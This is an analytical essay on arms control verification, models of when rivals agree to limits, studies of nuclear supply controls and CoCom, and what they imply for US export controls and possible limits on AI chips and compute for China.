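Suppose a missile base has 50 silos. Its owner declares that 30 missiles carry one warhead each and 20 carry three each, for a total of 90. Inspectors arrive in the country at short notice and name the base only after landing. The host must then stop moving missiles out of the base. There, officers tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile carries, and the inspectors choose one missile to check. The crew opens it and covers the re-entry vehicles so that the inspectors can count them without seeing their design. If an officer says that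 a covered object is not nuclear, the inspectors can check it with a radiation detector.

The order of these steps matters because the host must declare how many warheads each missile carries before it knows which one the inspectors will open. If ten of the 30 missiles declared with a single warhead really carry three, the base has 20 undeclared warheads, and inspectors who choose at random among all 50 missiles have a 20 per cent chance of picking one that carries them. Choosing only among the 30 raises the chance to 33 per cent. Finding the declared number on one missile does not prove that the other 49 declarations are correct.

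For a whole country, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of missiles with a false declaration, and n is the number of missiles that inspectors open. Suppose a country declares the full 1,550 warheads on 60 bombers and 640 missiles. It cheats by adding two warheads to some of the missiles, and the other side uses all ten warhead-counting inspections on missile bases, choosing at random.

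| Missiles with two extra warheads | Undeclared warheads | Chance of detection in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 12% | 47% |
| 32 | 64 | 40% | 92% |
| 64 | 128 | 65% | over 99% |
| 128 | 256 | 89% | over 99% |

Inspectors would therefore probably miss a handful of extra warheads, but would very probably catch a country that exceeded the limit by a sixth. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, proposed that verification be considered effective if it would expose a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Sixteen warheads added to 1,550 would not change the outcome of a war. Verifying a limit of 16 would require far better odds of detection, because one hidden warhead would matter much more.

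The calculation leaves out an advantage that each side has. A cheater could put its extra warheads on submarines at sea, where inspectors could not go. But satellites and intercepted communications may point inspectors to a suspicious base, so they do not choose at random.

New START inspectors could visit only declared facilities, so they could not have found a missile hidden elsewhere, even with many more than the 18 inspections a year the treaty allowed. Each side relied on satellites and spies to find such missiles. The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage, so a country could keep thousands of spares and load them after leaving the treaty.

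### Disputes over compliance

The early disputes were mostly about ambiguous pictures. In the 1970s American satellites photographed new Soviet silos that looked like missile launchers. New launchers would have broken the freeze. Soviet representatives told the consultative commission that the silos housed launch-control centres, and American officials came to accept this after watching the sites develop. The Soviet Union complained about large shelters American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction, and the United States made the shelters smaller. However, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, lists the control silos among alleged Soviet infractions and warns that legalistic defences can fail if they ignore the political context.

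The most serious dispute concerned a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could guide interceptors as well as warn of an attack, and big radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. In 1983, American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, facing across Soviet territory.

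Satellites could see the radar's location and direction, but the treaty also had an exception for radars that track objects in space, and Moscow claimed that this was one. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose, which photographs could not establish. The Reagan administration declared a violation. Soviet officials denied it for years, though they let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building in 1987. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Monitoring had detected the radar almost at once, but compliance took another six years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

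New START broke down in the opposite order, with verification failing first. The parties had carried out 328 inspections when the Covid pandemic stopped them in 2020, and they never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In late 2022 Russia rejected American efforts to restart them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that he could not let Americans into nuclear sites while NATO openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the numerical limits, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia stopped fulfilling the verification provisions and attending the consultative commission. The United States called the suspension unlawful and withheld its own data as a countermeasure.

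From then on, the United States had to rely on Russia's word and on satellites to judge whether Russia was keeping to the limits. Satellite images could still show how many silos and submarines Russia had but, as in 1972, not how many warheads a missile carried. By early 2025 the State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was within the warhead limit. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2024. Inspections had a fair chance of exposing that kind of violation over several years, while satellites had almost no chance.

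### The expiry of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one five-year extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep observing the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired without an American response. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that an extension would not have served the United States even if it had been legal. He objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not restrain China's build-up, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia replied that any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

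The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start new talks soon. The press reported an informal deal to keep the limits for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said an informal extension was hard to imagine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026), and no deal followed.

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations are under way in any format. He proposes that the nuclear powers start by freezing the size of their forces, much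 as the superpowers did in 1972.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that Washington and Moscow still notify each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. These older measures set no limits and need no inspectors, which is probably why they have outlasted the treaty.

### What the treaties take for granted

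All of these agreements depend on objects that a rival can count. Silos and submarines are large, distinctive and slow to build. When an object was harder to find, negotiators either left it out or negotiated better access. SALT I did not cover land-mobile ICBMs, which the United States wanted to ban because they would be hard to verify. START I covered them, but by then the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors. A rival could count AI chips only in large data centres.

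The parties also need rough parity, or an inequality that both can accept. In 1972 each side led in something. The United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 warheads each, while China has just over 600 and is still building, so an equal ceiling raises the same difficulty as it did for Northland and Southland. In November President Trump said that China would ask him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for ending its buildup, and that this was hard for him to do.

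One way around the problem is to count something the parties have in more similar numbers. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who observes that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. China might therefore accept that limit voluntarily, but a limit it does not expect to reach would restrain it very little. The proposal also has no formal verification system.

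Finally, breakout has to take longer than the other side needs to notice and respond. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice and SALT I on six. The parties could accept such short notice because loading spare warheads would have taken weeks for bombers, months for submarines and probably years for a whole silo force. Even a large increase would not have let either side destroy the other's submarines at sea, so the side attacked could still have retaliated. To keep breakout slow, negotiators banned systems for rapidly reloading launchers in New START. In the ABM Treaty, they placed the tightest restrictions on large radars, because a country that already had the radars could have added interceptors comparatively quickly.

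## When rivals deny and when they agree, in theory

An arms agreement that preserved two rivals' relative strength would save both of them money, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the real obstacle is inspection, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they find this incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

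### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states that bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. One can try to arm, which costs money and succeeds only some of the time. Success makes it permanently stronger, so it can demand better terms. The other state monitors it and may miss an attempt, but never gets a false alarm. It can also respond on its own with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own forces. Coe and Vaynman treat these responses as equivalent because each is a costly way to preserve relative power, and any of them ends the bargaining. Chip controls would be another such response. In the model, denial is therefore the alternative to an agreement, and a government cannot pursue both.

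A deal deters cheating if, leaving aside the discount on future gains:

chance of discovery × savings from the deal ≥ (chance of success × gain from success) − cost of trying

A successful attempt to get the new weapon becomes public at once, and monitoring may expose an unsuccessful one. Suppose the deal saves 20 units, the weapon is worth 50 to the state that gets it, and an attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating has an expected gain of 4, and monitoring has to catch at least 11 per cent of unsuccessful attempts to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected gain is 14 and monitoring has to catch at least 57 per cent.

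Monitoring also has an upper limit, because beyond some level of access the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the deal. Suppose that limit is the access needed to catch 40 per cent of attempts. A deal is then possible in the 10 per cent case, with any monitoring that catches between 11 and 40 per cent of attempts, but not in the 30 per cent case, where deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give.

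If inspections reveal nothing useful except compliance, the upper limit disappears, and Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is surprising because treaty negotiators took great care to keep breakout slow. They reason that under perfect monitoring, a cheater gets no bigger a head start than it would have had without a deal. That is true only if the other side has given up nothing in the meantime. If the United States had lifted its controls on chipmaking tools in exchange for a ceiling on Chinese compute, it would be worse off after a Chinese breakout than if it had never signed.

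The historical cases fit the model well. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes and organised his personal security. The United States was then helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing inspections of these sites even after it had suspended its programmes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

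The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a change in procedure can help rivals agree. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

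Coe and Vaynman also infer that the trade-off has caused a substantial part of all failures to control arms, because the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the size of those races does not show how often the trade-off prevented a deal, and three settings that they chose themselves cannot establish that.

### Technologies with civilian uses

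In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. They rate each technology on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

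| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections would expose other secrets, but states can often do without them (warships) |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail (drones, cyber weapons) |

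Their data cover 24 weapons technologies, and a technology can move from one cell to another. Space technology started in the easiest cell but left it around 1970, as satellites took on more roles and their purpose became harder to identify. Long-range rockets moved the other way. By the 1970s, civilian launch sites with rockets standing above ground looked nothing like missile silos, which made SALT easier to verify.

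AI chips would probably fall into the dead zone. A hospital and an air force can use the same processor, and an inspector inside a data centre might learn about its customers and their models. However, Vaynman and Volpe did not test their theory on anything like AI chips. They left out components such as microprocessors, along with the means of production, because states have had little to gain from jointly limiting them, and including them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was.

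A cap on total compute would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors could count every chip without asking what it was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Mechanised armies would then have been easy to detect, but the ban would have deprived everyone of cars and lorries. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such bargains, in which states give up civilian benefits to make a military limit easier to check. A low cap on compute would be one, since it would also restrict commercial AI.

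### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much a concern for relative gains, the wish for an advantage over others, prevents cooperation. Much of the debate uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives a typical set of payoffs. Applied to arms, each side loses 1 if both hold back and 5 if both arm. If only one arms, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. To represent concern for relative gains, let each side subtract a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own:

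| Weight on the rival's payoff | One-time gain from cheating | Cost of each later round without cooperation | Rounds of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, likewise finds that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. A crisis hotline, for example, benefits both sides, and neither gains a lead by cutting it off, so even bitter rivals have a reason to keep it. The United States and China could therefore agree on measures against accidents while refusing any limit on compute.

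Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. One reason is that a third country may sell the same chips. Suppose a sale is worth 3 units to the United States and 5 to China. Washington will refuse if it counts each unit China gains as a loss to itself of more than 0.6. But if the third country would make the sale anyway, China gets its 5 regardless, and the United States only loses its 3 by refusing. A government that cares about relative gains therefore has to get the other sellers to refuse too.

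Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces this concern to the threat of attack. The states in his model care only about their own absolute gains, but a state that gains more today can use its advantage to attack later. They can cooperate if war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, but otherwise each has to worry about the other's gains. On this view, the American wish for the largest possible lead depends on what officials think China could do with advanced AI, and that wish could weaken if they decided an AI lead was hard to use against a rival.

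In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist case instead of answering it, and that Powell leaves out other reasons to fear a rival's gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* rejects the whole distinction, because when states divide something fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. This is true of the ratio between American and Chinese compute, but the risk of an accident can fall for both countries at once.

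### Competition among sellers

Suppliers may not want to maintain export restrictions. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes a market in which suppliers compete for market share, and a buyer can use one seller's offer to get better terms from another, including weaker conditions on use. A buyer that can choose any four of ten suppliers to compete against each other has 210 possible combinations. Even a supplier negotiating alone with a buyer knows that the buyer could go elsewhere.

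The great powers try to restrict these sales. Gheorghe expects them to succeed most when one power dominates, less when there are two, and least when there are several. Hostility between the powers makes restriction harder. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which another state gave its weapons up. The pattern fits her theory, but ten states are not many, and much else changed over those decades.

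Her theory gives mixed predictions for chips. A Chinese buyer has no second supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines to play off against ASML, but it has more room to bargain over high-bandwidth memory, which has three large foreign makers. Great-power rivalry is a bigger problem than it was in the nuclear market. The United States and the Soviet Union could sometimes restrain third countries together, but in the chip market the other great power is the buyer.

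Gheorghe treats developing the technology at home as a separate route to the bomb. It costs more and may be less efficient, but outsiders have less power to interfere. Competition among suppliers therefore explains what a state can buy but little of what it can make, and China gets its compute both ways.

### What denial removes as domestic production grows

A simple model with illustrative numbers can show how much difference domestic production makes. Suppose that without any controls China would add 100 units of compute a year, some from imported chips and the rest from chips made in its own factories. Refusing to sell chips stops 80 per cent of the imports, and smugglers bring in the rest. Refusing to sell chipmaking tools and memory halves domestic output.

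compute removed = (0.8 × imports) + (0.5 × domestic output)

| Domestic share without controls | Removed by denying chips alone | Removed by denying chips and tools | Rise in domestic output that would cancel chip denial alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 77 | 720% |
| 30% | 56 | 71 | 187% |
| 50% | 40 | 65 | 80% |
| 70% | 24 | 59 | 34% |
| 90% | 8 | 53 | 9% |

Denying chips alone removes less of China's chip supply as the domestic share grows. It can also backfire if it pushes Chinese companies to buy from domestic factories and those factories expand. At a domestic share of 10 per cent, the factories would have to produce more than eight times as much to replace the lost imports. At 90 per cent, they would need to produce only 9 per cent more. AI Frontiers' warning that controls encourage substitutes is therefore much more serious once the domestic share is high.

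Denying tools, by contrast, affects more compute as production moves to China, so with both policies in place the total removed falls only from 77 units to 53. This result depends heavily on the assumption that tool denial halves domestic output. If Chinese toolmakers improved until tool denial cut output by only a tenth, the two policies together would remove just 17 units at a domestic share of 90 per cent.

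The table counts a chip made in Shanghai on a Dutch machine as domestic, so the domestic share does not measure self-sufficiency. Suppose China becomes fully self-sufficient and makes 100 units of compute a year with its own chips, memory and tools. With foreign machines, its factories could make 400. The United States adds 1,000. As with Southland, denial has not failed just because China is self-sufficient, since the lack of foreign machines still reduces China's output by 300 units a year and makes the gap in new compute 10 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

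How long the gap lasts depends on how fast each country's output grows. If Chinese output doubled every year while American output grew by 50% a year, they would be equal after about eight years. If both doubled every year, the ratio would stay at 10 to 1, although China would soon have far more compute than it has now.

### Is the move to arms control forced?

The argument that a move to mutual limits is forced starts from two premises, that China is learning to make its own AI chips and that refusing to sell chips to such a country does not work. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they allow at least three other outcomes.

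The United States could still deny China goods further up the supply chain. Chinese companies could stop needing Nvidia's chips long before they stop needing foreign lithography machines, memory or spare parts. The table shows that denying these may matter most when the domestic share is high.

Washington could also pursue export controls and arms control together. Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely, and that the Nixon administration combined several of these purposes in the ABM Treaty. Washington could negotiate a ceiling on the largest AI training runs and still refuse to sell China lithography machines. China might demand the machines in return for signing, but the two sides could bargain over that.

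Finally, the two countries might not reach an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when no level of inspection satisfies both sides, the result is more arming or conflict. The countries may not even hold talks. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the question of why adversaries negotiate at all comes before the question of how to enforce an agreement.

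Three more premises would make the argument valid:

1. Denial has stopped producing any worthwhile benefit at every stage of the supply chain, including tools and memory.
2. There is a limit on compute that both governments prefer to building freely, and that each can verify without exposing too much.
3. Whenever such a limit exists and denial no longer works, the two governments will agree to it.

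The premise about denial rules out continued denial and a combination of policies, and the other two premises rule out a failure to agree. Self-sufficiency supports only the premise about denial, and only if it extends to tools and closes most of the scale gap. The table of relative gains gives a reason to doubt the second premise if either government gives heavy weight to its rival's position.

Self-sufficiency could even make an agreement harder to verify. While China imports its chips, foreign sellers have records of how many they shipped. Once China makes its own, those records no longer help, and it can quickly build more if it decides to cheat. In the earlier example, raising a cheater's chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent raised the share of attempts that monitoring had to catch from 11 to 57 per cent. On the other hand, Washington would have more reason to negotiate if its controls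 had stopped working. Both effects follow from the models, but the models do not show which is larger for AI chips, or how often rivals in this position reach an agreement.

A weaker version of the argument relies only on the premise about denial. If denial no longer worked at any stage, a government that still wanted to limit China's compute without force or other pressure would need China's consent. This version is valid, but China could still refuse.

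## Statistical studies of nuclear supply controls

Since 1945 suppliers have offered nuclear technology to some countries and refused it to others, which gives researchers enough cases to compare statistically. They mainly ask whether a country that gets foreign help is more likely to build a bomb. If so, refusing help should slow the spread of weapons, but if countries do about as well on their own, a supplier cartel achieves little.

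### Help from abroad

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the broadest data, more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

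Counting agreements is a crude measure of help, because an agreement may deliver a great deal or almost nothing. Fuhrmann also counted every agreement a country had ever signed. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, object that this assumes the benefits last forever, although programmes have accidents and lose key staff.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Twelve received sensitive assistance, and three (25 per cent) acquired the bomb: China, Israel and Pakistan. About 4 per cent of the other countries did.

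Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model to allow for other differences between countries, such as wealth, rivalries and alliances. The model estimates how much each factor multiplies a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year. Sensitive assistance multiplied that chance by about eight. If a country had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year without such help, the help would raise its chance over twenty years from 2 per cent to 15 per cent.

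| Factor | Change in yearly risk, all countries | Change in yearly risk, 18 countries with a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | +711% | +338% |
| Industrial capacity | +2,986% | +2,546% |
| One point more democratic on a 20-point scale | +12% | +12% |

Industrial capacity, defined here as making steel domestically and being able to generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity, mattered much more than foreign help. This weakens the case for trying to deny technology to an industrial power.

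The estimate for sensitive assistance depends on very few cases. It remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, but not when he removed two of them. With all three included, the margin of error ranges from roughly a doubling of the risk to a 28-fold increase.

Kroenig also tested the effect of help with building ordinary reactors, and found that countries receiving it were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that some governments may have accepted reactors in return for giving up weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's finding, and Kroenig was one of four critics who responded to it in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than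 others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that such programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Hymans (2011) makes the stronger claim that civilian cooperation often hampers a developing country's capacity to build weapons. The case for withholding enrichment and plutonium technology is therefore considerably stronger than the case for withholding reactors.

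Brown and Kaplow studied the technical aid that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members, which the others had left out. They used logistic regression on data from 1972 to 2000 to estimate the probability that a country had a weapons programme in a given year. Most of the aid has nothing to do with weapons, so they looked separately at projects on reactors and the nuclear fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium. Going from the average of 0.7 active projects to 4.1 raised the estimated probability from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. For a country like Iran in 2000, a comparable increase added 12 percentage points.

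The main difficulty is establishing the direction of cause. Aid may encourage a government to start a weapons programme by making it cheaper, but a government that already wants the bomb may also ask for more aid. Brown and Kaplow found that aid still predicted the start of a programme three years later, though the evidence was weaker. They also quote a former inspector who said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the help of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

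### Who asks for help and who never tries

Foreign help can seem more effective than it is because governments that want nuclear weapons look for suppliers. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 are determined to get nuclear weapons, and that half of those 10 succeed with or without help. Eight of the 10 find a supplier, as do eight of the other 90, but none of the 90 builds a weapon. Four of the 16 countries with help then succeed (25 per cent), compared with one of the 84 without it (about 1 per cent). The success rate is about 21 times as high with help, even though help made no difference.

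Kroenig tried to correct for this by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, which roughly halved the estimated increase in risk. He also compared countries that received help with similar ones that did not, and the estimated increase rose to more than 1,200 per cent. Neither method can account for how badly a government wanted the bomb, which nobody can measure well. Suppliers' choices make the problem worse. In earlier work, Kroenig found that they prefer to help countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a powerful enemy has more reason to want nuclear weapons.

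The opposite error is to overlook countries that never started a nuclear weapons programme. Suppose 12 countries would start one if nobody threatened them, and the threat of sanctions deters nine. The other three want the bomb enough to accept sanctions, so they go ahead. Anyone who studies only the sanctioned countries will see three failures, even though the threat prevented nine of the 12 programmes.

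Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, although sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller found that the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start one. South Korea and Taiwan are partial exceptions to his argument, because American pressure worked on them after they had started programmes.

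The main weakness of Miller's explanation is that the decline in new programmes had other possible causes. Bell (2023) also credits American sanctions with deterring new programmes, but lists them alongside efforts to bring reluctant states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cooperation with the Soviet Union. Sanctions also differ from supply controls in that they threaten a country's trade and aid if it seeks the bomb, whereas supply controls try to withhold the parts. Miller's results could therefore be right even if export controls on centrifuge parts were useless.

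### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

The strongest argument against supply controls comes from historical cases. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined gas centrifuge development in twenty countries. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope needed for a weapon from the slightly heavier one that makes up most natural uranium. Each machine separates very little, so a plant needs many of them. Kemp, who had advised the State Department on non-proliferation, asked whether countries had needed foreign help to build these machines.

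Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many of today's developing countries could probably match. Kemp says limited access to technology once constrained countries seeking the bomb, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports that existing non-proliferation policies would not have prevented the programmes he studied.

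Kemp's explanation is that enriching uranium became easier while countries became more capable. America's early enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million. The basic design has changed little since, and Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build it without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

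Kemp also cites secret American and British government studies that had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. In an American report from around 1960, which the National Security Archive (2012) published, a contractor judged that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Such a plant is also very hard to detect. If a country can build one at home and hide it, controls on parts cannot be the main barrier to a bomb, and Kemp recommends that governments concentrate on why countries want nuclear weapons.

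Kemp's sample also has a selection problem. Countries with weak engineering are less likely to attempt a centrifuge, so the record of those that tried probably makes the task look easier than it would be for the rest. His claim about "nearly all" states is therefore an extrapolation. Building a working centrifuge is easier than keeping a whole plant of them running. Kroenig notes that inexperienced engineers often struggle to stop the spinning cylinders from crashing, and that help from people who have run such a plant can spare them much trial and error.

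Iraq's experience suggests that a country without enough of that help can lose years. Between 1981 and 1991, it tried centrifuges and several other enrichment methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, according to Kroenig. The weapons effort cost many billions of dollars and produced no bomb, but this does not show how much of that cost export controls caused. An Israeli air strike also destroyed Iraq's main reactor, and Kroenig's data include Iraq, which Italy helped, among the twelve countries that received sensitive assistance.

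Several countries also chose to import the technology. Kemp and two colleagues traced centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). These governments presumably expected imports to save them time or trouble, which they would lose if a supplier refused. Kemp's evidence undermines the idea that export controls can stop a determined country, but it is much weaker evidence that they cannot delay one, and a government that imposes controls may want only a few years of delay.

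### A fixed target and a moving one

Kemp's argument depends on his observation that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static". The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic device, and centrifuges designed in the 1960s can still produce it. A country whose engineering improves slowly will eventually be able to make a nuclear weapon, however far ahead the leading nuclear powers are.

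A company training the most advanced AI models has to keep up with chips that improve every year. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, but less than a quarter of the speed of the later B200. Huawei will fall further behind unless it improves its chips faster than Nvidia does.

Quantity also matters more for AI chips than for nuclear material, since one bomb's worth of uranium can change how a country's enemies treat it and a single chip can't. A Chinese manufacturer that learns to make a good chip must then make hundreds of thousands of them, with few defects and enough memory for each one, which gives suppliers many chances to hold it back. The work also requires large, specialized facilities. Huawei's total output is still small compared with Nvidia's.

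If a government is concerned about a particular danger from models of a known size, the target is fixed again. Even Southland could repeat GPT-4's training run within a day, and developers keep reducing the compute needed for the same performance. For dangers at that level, Kemp's argument applies to chips almost unchanged, and improvements at the frontier do not help the side denying chips.

The statistical results apply less well to AI compute, because they concern whether a country has a bomb or a weapons programme. Kroenig codes a country with one bomb the same as a country with a thousand. On that kind of measure, a control that halved China's compute supply would count as a complete failure, although it could greatly affect which models Chinese companies can train. His finding about industrial capacity also applies less well. China easily passes his test, but a country can have steel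 mills and power stations without being able to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

Miller's distinction between deterring a programme and stopping one is more useful. China is already making its own AI chips, so the United States has missed the stage at which sanctions worked best. Any future deterrent effect would also depend on China having something to gain by holding back. In a later commentary, Miller (2019) urged governments to provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a country agrees to a bargain, but the chip rules contain no such bargain.

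Kemp's alternative if supply controls fail, which is to reduce countries' motives for seeking weapons, differs from arms control between rivals. A government can offer a country protection so that it feels less need for a bomb, and the treaty that follows need not limit the protecting government's own weapons. Persuading China that it does not need compute would be much harder, because Chinese companies want it for commercial as well as military reasons.

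## What CoCom denied the Soviet Union and what it obtained anyway

The nuclear studies mostly concern countries that wanted a few weapons of a fixed design. The Soviet Union was a large industrial power trying to keep up with Western electronics as they improved, which is closer to China's position with AI chips. Soviet agencies worked hard to get goods that CoCom restricted.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

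Estimates of CoCom's effect are cautious. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites the economist Philip Hanson, who judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. It also cites Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort and estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. Controls account for only part of that lead.

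American officials did not agree on how big the lead was. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) puts the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in the mid-1980s. If the lead shrank steadily, it was about nine years in 1978, roughly twice Mountain's upper estimate. The two estimates may measure different things, such as weapons electronics and the ability to mass-produce chips. But if officials could not agree on the lead to within several years, they could hardly say how much of it CoCom had caused.

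Even a short delay mattered, because the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years. A country five years behind made chips with roughly a sixth as many transistors as the leader's, and a country 11 years behind made chips with about one forty-fifth as many. If export controls caused just two years of the Soviet lag, they halved the number of transistors Soviet factories could fit on a chip at any given time.

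The Soviet bloc's computers lagged by a similar amount. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the bloc's copies, the Ryad series, went into production in the early 1970s. By then IBM was selling the next generation, the 370, which the Soviet Union also copied.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of controls

No one can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed without the embargo, so the closest substitute for a clean test is to compare periods of looser and tighter controls. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and that the technology gap did not close. They conclude that Soviet failings probably mattered more than the embargo.

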